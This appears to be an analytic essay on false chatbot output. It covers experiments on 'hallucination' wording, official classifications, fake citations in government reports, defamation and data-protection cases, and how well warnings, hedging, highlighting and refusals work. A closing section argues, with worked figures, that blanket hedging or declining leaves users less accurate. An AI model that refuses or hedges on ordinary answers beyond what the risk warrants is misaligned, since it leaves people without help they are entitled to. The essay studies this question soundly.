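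This supports part of what the critics claim, since a few minutes of human-like presentation led people to attribute more of a mind to the machine. But the critics also expect such beliefs to produce misplaced trust, and people who had seen the companion video trusted a model's output less than those who had seen the video about its uses (4.31 versus 4.77 on a seven-point scale). People may see a model as a companion without considering it a reliable source of information.

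Nine months later the team tested how people use a model's answers. Another 604 participants saw one of the same videos or none, then answered eight difficult two-choice questions with help from an invented language model named Theta. One question was whether people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves, including some right answers and some wrong ones. The researchers measured reliance by how often a participant's answer matched Theta's.

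The videos again affected what people believed about the model's mind but did not change overall reliance. The one exception was that people who had watched the explanation of word prediction relied less on Theta when its answer contradicted itself. The explanation may have helped them take that warning sign seriously. This is encouraging but of limited use, because most false answers don't contradict themselves.

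The videos differed in content as well as wording, so their effects can't be attributed to wording alone. Hou and colleagues changed the vocabulary but did not ask what people believed about the machine's mind. Neither team tested the critics' claim that the word "hallucination" gives people a false idea of how a chatbot works. To test it directly, researchers could describe the same false answer to several groups, calling it a "hallucination", a "fabrication" or a "wrong answer" depending on the group. They would then ask people whether the chatbot produces true answers differently from false ones, and whether its next answer needs checking.

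### Repeated exposure

Critics can reply that an hour in an experiment poorly represents real life, where people come across human-like descriptions of AI for years. Hou and colleagues accept that this is possible. An effect too small to detect after one text could build up over many, or could matter because it reaches millions of people.

Simple arithmetic shows what the reply depends on. Suppose each encounter with a word shifts a belief by an amount e, and a share r of the accumulated shift survives until the next encounter. After n encounters the total shift is

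e(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r),

which approaches e/(1 − r) as n grows. Let e be 0.02 standard deviations, far too small for Hou and colleagues to have detected. If 95% of the shift survives each time, the total approaches 0.4 standard deviations, which would be a substantial effect. If only half survives, it never exceeds 0.04. These figures are invented, but they show that a great deal depends on how long the effect lasts, and an experiment with one session doesn't measure that.

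About 89% of the participants had already used a chatbot, and most had probably read or heard plenty of descriptions of AI in human terms. If such language has a lasting effect, it had already affected both groups, and one more text would add little. This could explain why the experiment found almost no effect, but it would also make the critics' claim hard to test this way.

Repetition could also weaken a metaphor. Programmers who find a bug rarely think of insects, and "hallucination" may be coming to mean only "false answer from an AI". Using a chatbot can also counteract what people have heard about it. In the second experiment by Chen and colleagues, people who had watched the companion video rated the model's cognitive capacities at 5.83 if they answered before using Theta and at 5.41 if they answered afterwards. Across all groups, these ratings fell from 5.58 in November 2024 to 5.22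 in August 2025, although the team had selected the two samples slightly differently. If human-like language was steadily raising the ratings over those months, something else lowered them by more.

A longer experiment could settle more of this question. Volunteers could install a browser extension and be randomly split into two groups. For one group, the extension would replace "hallucination" with "false answer" on every page they read. After three months, researchers could compare what the two groups believe about chatbots and how often they check an answer. They would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations. The extension couldn't undo the effects of years of earlier reading, but a newspaper that changed its style guide now would face the same limitation.

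## What policymakers understand and how official texts classify the problem

Even if the word "hallucination" has little effect on ordinary readers, it could still do harm by misleading the people who write laws and buy software for governments. A legislator who pictures a chatbot as a mind that sometimes sees things that aren't there may write the wrong rules for it. Critics often say policymakers are misled in this way but seldom offer measurements. Official texts and governments' reactions to false output in their own documents provide some indirect evidence.

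### Confabulation and information integrity in the US guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists twelve risks in the generative AI volume of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), with "confabulation" and "information integrity" as separate entries.

NIST defines confabulation as confidently stated but false content that may mislead users. The definition also covers output that departs from the user's instructions or contradicts an earlier statement, so it is not limited to false output. In a footnote, NIST acknowledges complaints that "hallucination" and "fabrication" attribute human characteristics to machines, but does not mention there that "confabulation" is open to the same complaint.

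Information integrity concerns how a society creates, exchanges and consumes information. In the main text, NIST says that generative AI can make it easier to produce misinformation unintentionally, "particularly if the content stems from confabulations". It therefore treats confabulation as a fault in the system and misinformation as one possible result. In another footnote, NIST suggests one way of grouping the twelve risks, with confabulation among malfunctions and information integrity among misuses by humans. Taken alone, this grouping would support people who see false output as a product fault. It doesn't fit unintentional misinformation well, since a person who passes on a false answer in good faith isn't misusing anything, though NIST does note that some risks belong in more than one group.

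NIST's guidance is voluntary. Among other actions, NIST suggests verifying the sources and citations in a system's output before and after release. It also concedes that the scale and impact of confabulation are difficult to estimate.

The volume's future is uncertain. In June 2026, NIST still listed it on the web page for the *AI Risk Management Framework* but was revising that parent framework. According to a notice above the online text of the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the parent framework. The instruction does not mention the generative AI volume. If NIST applied it to both, it would have to remove the passage linking confabulation to misinformation but could leave the entry on confabulation almost unchanged. An American agency that wants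 to keep working on false answers may therefore find it safer to call them a product fault, though this practical advantage has no bearing on whether false answers misinform people.

### European, British and international texts

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but it mostly regulates AI systems according to their intended use. Systems with high-risk uses, such as selecting job applicants, must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. A general chatbot does not count as high-risk merely because people ask it about their health. The Act's preamble mentions misinformation in a passage on AI-generated content that people cannot tell from human work, and the corresponding duty is to disclose that the content is artificial. Anyone who publishes AI-written text on a matter of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial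 responsibility for it. Readers cannot judge from this disclosure whether the text is true.

The Act places further duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, who must assess and reduce "systemic risks". They can follow a code of practice to show that they comply, which artificialintelligenceact.eu describes as a voluntary tool. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the four risks that the code requires providers to assess in every case:

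- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

False output is not among the systemic risks the code names. Manipulation comes closest, but a chatbot that gets a registration deadline wrong isn't manipulating anyone. Providers must also look for other systemic risks, for example to public health. An appendix to the code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) lists model tendencies that could contribute to such risks, including a tendency to "hallucinate", to produce misinformation or to obscure sources. The code thus groups hallucination and misinformation in one entry, while NIST treats them separately. A provider who follows the code has to consider whether false output could cause large-scale harm, but does not have to meet a particular error rate.

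Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, classify "hallucination" as a malfunction, in a section on reliability. Their examples include invented legal precedents and outdated information about events. They discuss influence and manipulation separately, under malicious use, and overreliance on machines under risks to human autonomy. Anyone who accepts the argument from effect would group these topics together, because a false answer does its harm when somebody believes it.

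The same report finds that false output has become less common, but that no combination of methods makes AI reliable enough for critical uses. It was written to inform governments and makes no policy recommendations, so its classification creates no duty, though governments may still adopt it. *International AI safety report 2026*, a short official summary from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, gives "misleading information" as its example of a malfunction.

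In Britain, the Online Safety Act 2023 makes it an offence to send a message that one knows to be false, intending to cause non-trivial harm. Because the offence depends on knowledge and intent, it does not cover a chatbot's mistake or a person who forwards the mistake believing it to be true. The government's *AI Playbook* (2025), guidance for civil servants, treats hallucination as a limitation of the technology and calls for meaningful human control.

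| Text | Term for false output | How it is classed | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's generative AI volume | Confabulation | A malfunction that can lead to misinformation | Voluntary advice |
| EU code of practice | "Hallucinate", beside misinformation | A tendency that may contribute to systemic risk | Providers consider it when assessing risks |
| International AI Safety Report | Hallucination | A malfunction | No recommendation |
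| UK false communications offence | None | Outside the offence unless a person knows the message is false | No penalty for honest error |

None of these texts limits the share of a chatbot's answers that may be false, and none contains a general duty of truth like the one Wachter and colleagues propose.

*The Concern Around Saying AI ‘Hallucinates’*, a United Nations University commentary that is not UN policy, comes closer to the critics' view. In it, the university's rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, argues that the word makes errors sound mysterious and shifts blame from developers to the machine. His suggested replacements include "data-driven fabrication", although NIST's commenters had objected to "fabrication" for the same reason that he objects to "hallucination". The essay also states that a model lacks an inherent mechanism for saying "I don't know". That claim seems out of date, since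 the essay appeared in August 2025, the month in which OpenAI released GPT-5, and one model in that family often declined to answer.

### Invented sources in government documents

In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte delivered a report to Australia's employment department on a computer system that penalises welfare recipients. An academic noticed that the report cited works that did not exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee, according to an Associated Press story cited in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026). A month later, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) described similar faults in the firm's report for a Canadian province on a shortage of nurses and doctors. Several of the fake studies cited in that report were attributed to real researchers.

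Both governments had paid a well-known firm, and its reputation was a poor substitute for looking up the references. The cases don't show that the reports' conclusions were wrong, since a report can contain false references and still make sound recommendations.

In May 2025, a US commission led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published its "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health. The news site NOTUS found that seven of the studies it cited did not exist. The White House called the errors "formatting issues" and issued a corrected version.

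Kennedy's department faced the same problem in court a year later. It had announced new conditions for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy, including a requirement to teach "body literacy", roughly an understanding of how a healthy body works. The notices cited seven articles to support this requirement, but according to a declaration filed by the plaintiffs' side, five could not be found as cited. Two appeared to be entirely made up, and the other three had titles similar to those of articles in different journals.

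The judge, Christopher Cooper of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2026), remarked that such references are "a hallmark of AI-generated citations", but he made no finding on whether anyone had used a chatbot. In August 2026 he temporarily blocked the new conditions but did not order the department to restore grants it had already cancelled. The citations take up one paragraph of his 61-page opinion, although HealthDay (2026) presented the ruling as one about studies that appear not to exist. Cooper also found that the conditions were probably too vague and that the department had not explained its change of policy, so he might well have reached the same result if every reference had been real.

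South Africa's cabinet approved a draft national policy on AI, which the government published for comment on 10 April 2026 (African News Agency, 2026). The government withdrew the draft on 26 April, after it emerged that at least 10% of its academic references were fictitious. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that the draft had itself championed "vigilant human oversight".

The other document was a white paper on citizenship and immigration. Journalists at News24 found that 102 of its 148 references were fake, according to allAfrica. TechCentral reports that the department's first review suggested someone had added the list afterwards, because the text did not cite the references. If so, the fake references did not shape the policy, but they made it look better researched than it was. The American grant notices are more troubling in this respect because they used the missing studies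 to support a specific requirement.

A small amount of checking would probably have caught all of this. If a share f of the references is false and a reviewer looks up k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false reference is about

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

In the AI policy, where 10% of the references were false, looking up ten at random would have given a 65% chance of finding at least one false reference, and looking up 22 would have given a 90% chance. For the immigration white paper, looking up three would have given a 97% chance, so it is very unlikely that anyone at the department or in the cabinet's offices looked up even three references at random and acted on the result.

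It is unclear why nobody checked the references. Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references* describes a parliamentary hearing at which an official traced the references in the AI policy to a Chilean document that staff had translated from Spanish, but would not confirm that the fictitious ones came from there. Nobody had disclosed using AI, so reviewers may have assumed that a colleague had read the sources. Effort also matters. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions and were less likely to correct wrong ones when a correction took extra work. If officials behave similarly, requiring someone to open every source before approval would do more than a general reminder to be careful. The immigration department has promised to add AI checks and declarations to its approvals.

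Courts catch such errors more reliably, because an opposing lawyer has a reason to look up each case. A New York judge imposed a $5,000 fine over the 2023 brief that cited decisions invented by ChatGPT. In June 2025, the High Court in London dealt with a claim in which 18 of the 45 cited cases did not exist, and warned that lawyers who fail to check AI research against authoritative sources could face contempt proceedings. According to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ watchdog flags own lawyers over AI fabrications, lies to court* (2026), the US Justice Department's ethics office found that two of the department's own lawyers had broken conduct rules by misusing AI. One had also made false statements to a court about it.

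These sanctions fall on the person who signed the document, whether or not anyone calls the error a hallucination. They do little for the wider public, because a person who asks a chatbot about a medicine has no opposing lawyer to check the answer.

### False statements about people

A company can be sued for defamation if its chatbot gives a false answer about a named person. Defamation law generally requires that the statement reach at least one person other than its subject, so a private chat can be enough. It also usually requires some fault. Because a program has no state of mind, the dispute is about what the company knew and how careful it was.

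In the best-known American ruling, a Georgia state court in May 2025 rejected a claim against OpenAI by Mark Walters, a radio host. A journalist had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it generated an answer in which Walters was accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit. The court held that a reader in the journalist's position could not reasonably have taken the answer as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings and what the journalist already knew. It also found that OpenAI had not been negligent and that Walters had suffered no damage, since the journalist had not believed the answer.

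This reasoning resembles the argument from effect because it centered on what the reader was likely to believe. But another reader, who knew nothing else about Walters, might have believed the claim. The trial court's ruling does not bind other courts, so it is a weak basis for predicting the outcome of such a case. Robby Starbuck, an American activist, sued Meta over its chatbot's claim that he had taken part in the 2021 riot at the US Capitol. The parties settled in August 2025, which left the legal questions open.

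Fault matters less in European data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to correct or erase inaccurate data, so an honest mistake can breach it. Italy's data protection authority included inaccurate answers among its reasons for restricting ChatGPT in March 2023. It lifted the restriction a month later, after OpenAI had made several changes, including letting people request the erasure of information they considered inaccurate. OpenAI told the authority that correcting such information was not technically possible at the time.

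In April 2024, the privacy organisation noyb filed a complaint on this point with the Austrian authority, saying that ChatGPT kept inventing a birthday for a public figure and that OpenAI would not correct it. In March 2025, noyb complained to the Norwegian authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT had described as the murderer of two of his sons. ChatGPT's answer mixed this false story with true details, such as his home town. These complaints show how the accuracy rule might apply to language models, but they are only allegations and do not establish what the law requires.

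In May 2024, a task force of European data protection authorities concluded that warning users about errors is not enough to satisfy the accuracy rule. It observed that users are likely to take ChatGPT's answers about people as accurate, whether or not they are. The Georgia court, by contrast, had given considerable weight to such warnings.

Data protection law, including its accuracy rule, covers only information about identifiable people. A living person can complain if a chatbot invents a crime and attributes it to them, but nobody can use the accuracy rule against an invented side effect of a drug, although that false answer may put more people at risk.

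### Whether human-like terms blur responsibility

The fullest case about policymakers comes from the think tank Brookings, whose *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) starts with sentences such as "AI makes a decision". People choose the training data, set the thresholds and decide how to use the result. A law that names the machine as the actor can hide those people, making it less clear who must test the system or pay for a failure.

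The choice of words also affects enforcement. An inspector cannot tell whether a system meets a contract that requires it to "see an apple", but can test it against one that specifies the type of image and the permitted error rate. Brookings objects to "hallucination" partly for this reason, since the word covers problems as different as missing sources, unclear prompts and manipulated training data. The proposed remedy is to use verbs such as "classify" or "rank", reserve "decide" for people and institutions, and name the developer or operator who has each duty.

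The point about enforcement is persuasive for contracts and statutes, where a vague verb can decide a dispute. But "confabulation" and "false output" also group together the same causes, so an engineer needs a diagnosis in each case, whichever term is used. The commentary also mentions that many American state laws already specify who must test, disclose and monitor systems, which suggests that legislators can assign duties clearly while using human-like language elsewhere.

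South Africa provides a rough test of the claim about responsibility, because one department used the metaphor of hallucination, another used plain words, and the immediate consequences were the same. *Home Affairs suspends two officials over AI use*, the Department of Home Affairs' announcement that it had suspended two senior officials, uses the word "hallucinations". The communications department, responsible for the AI policy, blamed "the irresponsible use of AI tools" and also suspended two people, according to BusinessTech's *Officials suspended over fake AI sources in government policy*. Its minister, Solly Malatsi, had already said that the failure was "not a mere technical issue", as Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026) reports.

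The two cases are evidence against the strong claim that officials who say "hallucination" will not hold anyone responsible, but two is a very small number, and the communications department acted after Home Affairs had set an example. They are weaker evidence against a narrower claim about developers. Both departments disciplined their own staff, which leaves open whether the company that made the tool should also be held responsible. Calling the error "irresponsible use" arguably directs attention away from that company more than "hallucination" does.

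Plain language, like human-like metaphor, can obscure responsibility if it describes the wrong problem. The White House's phrase "formatting issues" contains no such metaphor, but it made missing studies sound like minor punctuation errors.

In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia, Canada, ordered Air Canada to compensate Jake Moffatt because its chatbot had wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this because a company is responsible for all the information on its website. The chatbot answered him in November 2022, before ChatGPT came out, so it may not have been a language model, but the tribunal's reasoning would apply equally to one.

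News coverage provides some support for Brookings. The headline of *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) refers to "Five times AI hallucinations put governments in a spot". This wording presents hallucinations as the cause of the governments' trouble, although officials or their contractors put the text into the documents. However, the summary directly under the headline raises the question of accountability, which the headline leaves out.

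### What is known about officials' understanding

There is little direct evidence on whether the word misleads policymakers. Brookings and United Nations University present arguments and examples, but no surveys or interviews of officials. Studies that did involve officials measured other things. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed officials' opinions about what AI would do and how to regulate it. These opinions do not show whether an official knows how a chatbot comes to invent a reference.

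Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, came closer to testing the effect of language. They emailed more than 7,300 US state legislators different messages about AI policy. Messages built around a story or expert information drew over 30% more engagement than messages with basic facts, and stories drew at least as much as expert information. This suggests that presentation affects which AI policy messages legislators pay attention to. It does not show that they believe what a metaphor implies, because a legislator could open a link while holding any view of how AI works.

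The experiments that found little effect of human-like wording were done on the general public, and their results may not apply to legislators. Legislators have advisers who can correct a false impression, but they also hear more from companies with products to sell. One legislator's mistaken idea can affect millions of people if it is written into a statute.

The NIST guidance shows that at least some people who advise governments understand how false output arises. But specialists wrote it, and a minister may never read it. The people who wrote the South African draft had written down the right principle and still published the fictitious references, so such texts are not reliable evidence of understanding in practice.

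## Whether measures against misinformation work on false chatbot answers

A government that treated false output as misinformation would probably start with the measures it already uses against rumours, such as warning labels, fact-checks and advice to check sources. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that fact-checkers' labels reduce both belief in false content and sharing of it. But fact-checkers examine a post before they label it, and usually nobody has examined a chatbot's answer before the user reads it. A label must therefore either go on every answer or depend on a machine's estimate of which answers are wrong.

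### General warnings

The simplest measure is a standing notice that the chatbot can make mistakes. *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) tested one on 419 people in the US. Each participant read 18 answers by GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. Six were true, six contained a subtle falsehood and six an obvious one. For example, one question asked what colour the sun is when viewed from space. The true answer was white, the subtly false one pale violet and the obviously false one neon green. For about half the participants, every answer came with a notice that it might contain inaccurate information. The table shows how accurate participants thought the answers were, on a scale from 1 to 5.

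| Type of answer | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| True | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Subtly false | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Obviously false | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The warning made people more doubtful of false answers without changing their opinion of true ones. But it had less effect on subtle falsehoods, which people were already more likely to believe. Even with the warning, participants recognised only 32% of these, up from 25%. They also liked and shared false answers about as often as before. Because two-thirds of the answers were false, participants soon had more reason to keep paying attention to the warning than someone whose chatbot is wrong once in 20 answers.

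An earlier study by the team that compared a chatbot with a scientist on sunscreen tested a disclaimer on 508 people in Germany. The disclaimer was that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and the quality of its answers uncertain. It had no significant effect on how trustworthy participants found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. This need not contradict the American result, because all the information from the German chatbot was correct, and Nahar and colleagues also found no effect on true answers. A greater concern is that 55% of the German participants failed a question about whether they had received any information on the chatbot's sources, although excluding them did not change the result.

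A warning can also lower people's opinion of a chatbot without reducing its influence. Ibrahim and colleagues had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that was instructed to take their side. Some saw a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted the chatbot 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations less, but were about as convinced as the other participants that they had been in the right. A modest effect on that conviction remains possible, because the plausible range extended to about 0.2 standard deviations, above the 0.15 the team had set as the smallest effect worth caring about. Flattery may also be harder to discount than a wrong date, since it concerns how people see themselves, and Ibrahim and colleagues leave open whether warnings about errors have the same weakness. Their result is still a reason to distrust any test of a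 warning that measures only people's opinion of the chatbot.

### Expressed uncertainty

A chatbot can also express doubt about a particular answer. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources. Most participants also saw answers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot, half of which were wrong. In one group, a randomly chosen half of the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". Another group saw impersonal versions such as "It's not clear, but".

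The first-person phrase reduced agreement with the system from 81% to 75% and raised participants' accuracy from 64% to 73%. The impersonal phrase had weaker effects that could have been due to chance. In an analysis not planned in advance, the team separated the questions the system got right from those it got wrong.

| What participants saw | Accuracy when the system was right | Accuracy when the system was wrong |
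|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 78% | 65% |
| AI answers, no doubt expressed | 89% | 33% |
| Half the answers with "I'm not sure, but" | 90% | 48% |
| Half the answers with "It's not clear, but" | 89% | 40% |

Wrong answers lowered people's accuracy by about 32 percentage points, and the first-person phrase expressing doubt reduced that loss by nearly half. The phrase also seemed to help with wrong answers that did not include it. People in this group judged those correctly 44% of the time, compared with 33% for people who never saw any doubt, so a few admissions of uncertainty may make people more careful in general. But this group was also less keen to use the system (2.91 on a five-point scale, down from 3.25), which gives companies a reason to avoid the phrase.

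A larger and newer experiment, reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), found much weaker effects. The researchers showed each of 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of one chatbot answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers were wrong, including one that gave a starting dose five times too high. Most participants also saw a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label, a percentage or a cautious phrase, which the researchers assigned regardless of whether the answer was right.

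Signs of low confidence reduced the average accuracy rating from 3.77 to 3.62 out of 5, with no detectable difference in their effect on right and wrong answers. Wrong answers were rated lower than right ones by about the same amount. If the signs had always matched the truth, the gap between right and wrong answers would have been about 0.3 points instead of 0.15. That improvement would be small when a wrong answer could poison somebody.

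The two experiments may have had different results because they measured different things. Participants in the medical experiment could search the internet, and did so for 34% of the answers that expressed doubt in the first person, compared with 23% of the others. If phrases like "I'm not sure" help mainly by prompting people to check other sources, then asking people to rate a screenshot won't capture most of the benefit.

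People also disagree about what a confidence score means. In eight interviews, Warren and colleagues found that some people took it as the chance that the answer was right and others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. For someone like her, a score such as "85% confident" could do more harm than no score.

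Expressions of doubt help only if they appear on the answers that are likely to be wrong. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews research in which models rarely hedged, and cites a 2023 study in which they reported an average confidence of 94% regardless of how good their explanations were. It also describes a training method that made models' hedging match their uncertainty better. Steyvers and colleagues had found that models' internal probabilities separate right from wrong answers fairly well, so much of the information needed for accurate hedging seems to exist, but it is up to developers to get it into the text.

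### Marking or hiding doubtful passages

A long answer may contain one false sentence among many true ones, and a general expression of doubt doesn't help the reader find it. *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) tested colouring each phrase from red to green according to how well a source supported it. In two experiments with 208 participants, people preferred this design, found the answers easier to check and trusted the system more. About half of the answer in the first experiment was wrong, so more trust was not obviously a good result. People may have trusted the system more because it marked its errors, but the experiments recorded ratings and did not test whether anyone became better at spotting the errors.

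Do and Geyer (2025) tested whether measures against misinformation work on false chatbot answers in *Hide or Highlight*. They gave 148 IBM employees short biographies written by ChatGPT, in which 43% of the claims were false on average. Participants then judged whether a statement about the person was correct, and could follow a link to Wikipedia to check.

| Version of the biography | Trust (1 to 5) | Correct judgements |
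|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 3.22 | 78% |
| False parts highlighted | 3.23 | 66% |
| True parts highlighted | 3.31 | 78% |
| False parts removed | 3.87 | 86% |
| False parts made vague | 3.87 | 90% |

People trusted the text most when its false parts were removed or made vague (for example, by replacing "Paris in 1950" with "another country in the 1950s"). They also made better judgements with these versions than when the false parts were highlighted. Compared with the unmarked text, however, neither removing the false parts nor making them vague significantly improved judgements, and the lower score for highlighting could also be due to chance.

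The test favored hiding false claims, because readers of the edited biography saw nothing to support the false statements they had to judge, whereas readers of the other versions had just seen them presented as fact. Human annotators had also identified the errors beforehand, and the researchers corrected the vague versions by hand. An automatic detector would miss some errors. If it caught 80% of the false claims in such a biography and left the true ones alone, about 13% of the remaining claims would still be false. Readers would then be giving extra trust to a text with unmarked errors.

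### Verification tools

Liao and Sundar's *Chat but Verify* also tested ways of getting people to check answers in its experiment with the false health assistant. Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others had to click a button that checked whether evidence supported the answer, or could choose to click it, and the rest had neither the icon nor the button. The icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked the button. McVerry reports that nearly half of those who had a choice clicked it.

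People who choose to check are probably more sceptical to begin with, so some of their lower trust may not be due to the tool. The compulsory button is a fairer test because it doesn't select for sceptics, but few people would tolerate one after every answer. The experiment also used only false answers, so a tool that made people doubt everything would have looked just as successful. Only a test that included true answers could rule this out.

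Tools that check an answer only when the reader clicks a button protect only the people who click. If a company has a program that can reliably detect a plain falsehood, such as the claim that ginger works better than chemotherapy, it could run the program before showing the answer. Leaving the check to a button makes sense when checking is slow or expensive, or when the evidence is mixed and the reader needs to weigh it.

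### Fact-checking

Fact-checkers usually find a claim in circulation, investigate it and publish a verdict. Shao's *New sources of inaccuracy?* argues that fact-checks, and "accuracy nudges" that prompt people to think about whether something is true, are insufficient for false output because they often assume a communicator with intentions. This seems the smaller problem for fact-checks, because an article explaining that bees do not power computers is equally correct whether a hoaxer or a chatbot made the claim. The larger problem is that fact-checkers do not know that the chatbot's answer exists or who received it. Nudges mostly aim to stop people from sharing falsehoods, but someone who gets a false answer about a medicine may act on it without sharing it.

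Corrections can work very well when they reach the right person, as they did when Costello and colleagues told participants exactly which claims had been false. Only the chatbot's provider could do this for ordinary users, and only if it keeps their conversations. It could, for example, notify everyone whose answer had contained a particular wrong drug dose. Users would lose some privacy, because the provider would have to search their medical questions to find those affected.

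Fact-checkers can also ask chatbots common questions, publish the errors they find, and report them to the developers. This work is useful, but it is a form of product testing.

### Source links

Links to sources let users check an answer without relying on the chatbot's own assessment of its accuracy, but most people don't open them. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports that users clicked on references about 12% of the time with ChatGPT, the highest rate among the chatbots compared. Satisfaction stayed high even with systems whose references were less accurate. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people checked citations less than 10% of the time, and those who checked tended to trust the answers less.

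Surveys suggest that more people check chatbot answers, but self-reports may overstate checking. Only 39 of the 1,000 AI users surveyed by Warren and colleagues said they never verified answers. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, people said they had relied on their own reading of the linked sources for about two-thirds of the questions, but they had clicked a link for only about a third. Some had apparently read only the titles of the links.

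Citing a highly credible source may discourage people from checking a chatbot's answer. In *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, Knor, Reiss and colleagues showed 1,417 Germans answers about the 2024 European elections, varying the sources, disclaimers, topic and truth of each answer, and asked which answers they would verify. Neither disclaimers nor cited sources made people more likely to choose to verify an answer, and highly credible sources made them less likely to. Trusting a credible source is reasonable if it supports the claim, but a chatbot can cite a respected newspaper for something the newspaper never reported.

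Looking something up also does not guarantee a better result. Yazan and colleagues found that people kept relying on a chatbot when they also had web search, and that using the search did not predict higher accuracy. Links to sources are still useful because they let auditors and the careful minority of users find errors, which the developer can then fix for everyone.

### Declining to answer

Training a model to say "I don't know" removes the false answer, so readers don't have to resist it. Tests that deduct points for confident errors support this training by removing the reward for guessing. Declining to answer whenever two answers disagreed removed a few of GPT-5's right answers and many more wrong ones, so the potential gain is large. Making a model more careful can also help while still letting it answer, as the instruction to use only accurate arguments did in the experiments on conspiracy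 theories. But these results cover only what models wrote, and a user who gets no answer may find a worse one elsewhere.

The medical experiment allows a rough comparison, because one group had no AI answers and nearly all of them searched the internet. If the chance that the chatbot is wrong is w, a user's expected accuracy is

(1 − w) × R + w × W,

where R is the user's accuracy when the chatbot is right and W is the accuracy when it is wrong. In the group that saw first-person doubt, R was 92.9% and W was 43.6% for answers stated plainly, and 89.2% and 52.0% for answers that expressed doubt. The figures for people without AI answers, 77.9% and 64.7%, can stand in for a chatbot that declines.

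| Chance that the chatbot is wrong | States the answer plainly | Says "I'm not sure, but" | Declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 85% | 77% |
| 40% | 73% | 74% | 73% |
| 60% | 63% | 67% | 70% |

On these figures, expressing doubt starts to help when the chance of an error is above about 31%, and declining becomes the best choice above about 47%. The exact thresholds mean little, since they come from eight questions and uncertain estimates, and they count every mistake as equally serious. It would be sensible to decline at a much lower chance of error when the question is about a drug dose. But the pattern explains why blanket caution is a poor policy and why the benefit depends on identifying which answers are unreliable. If a chatbot is right nine times out of ten, expressing doubt about every answer makes its users slightly less accurate, and always declining makes them much less accurate.

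Refusals can also drive users away, depending partly on how the chatbot words them. Do and Geyer cite a study in which a refusal that offered a related topic frustrated people less than a flat one. Their own results suggest that leaving out doubtful details can even increase trust. A company is therefore less likely to lose users with a shorter answer than with one full of "I'm not sure", at least as long as users don't notice what is missing.

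### Which classification the results favour

The results favour remedies that treat false output as a product fault. General warnings, which a regulator could require without changing the model, help least with the errors that people find hardest to spot. More targeted measures depend on knowing which answer or passage is doubtful, and usually only the provider can act on that before anyone reads it.

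False output could still be misinformation even though general warnings about it are weak. A notice on a social network saying that some posts are false might do just as little, and labels work there because somebody has found the false posts. Research on misinformation also measures what readers believe, which ordinary product testing does not. Counting errors alone would not have shown a developer that people judge a biography better when its false parts are missing than when they are highlighted in orange.
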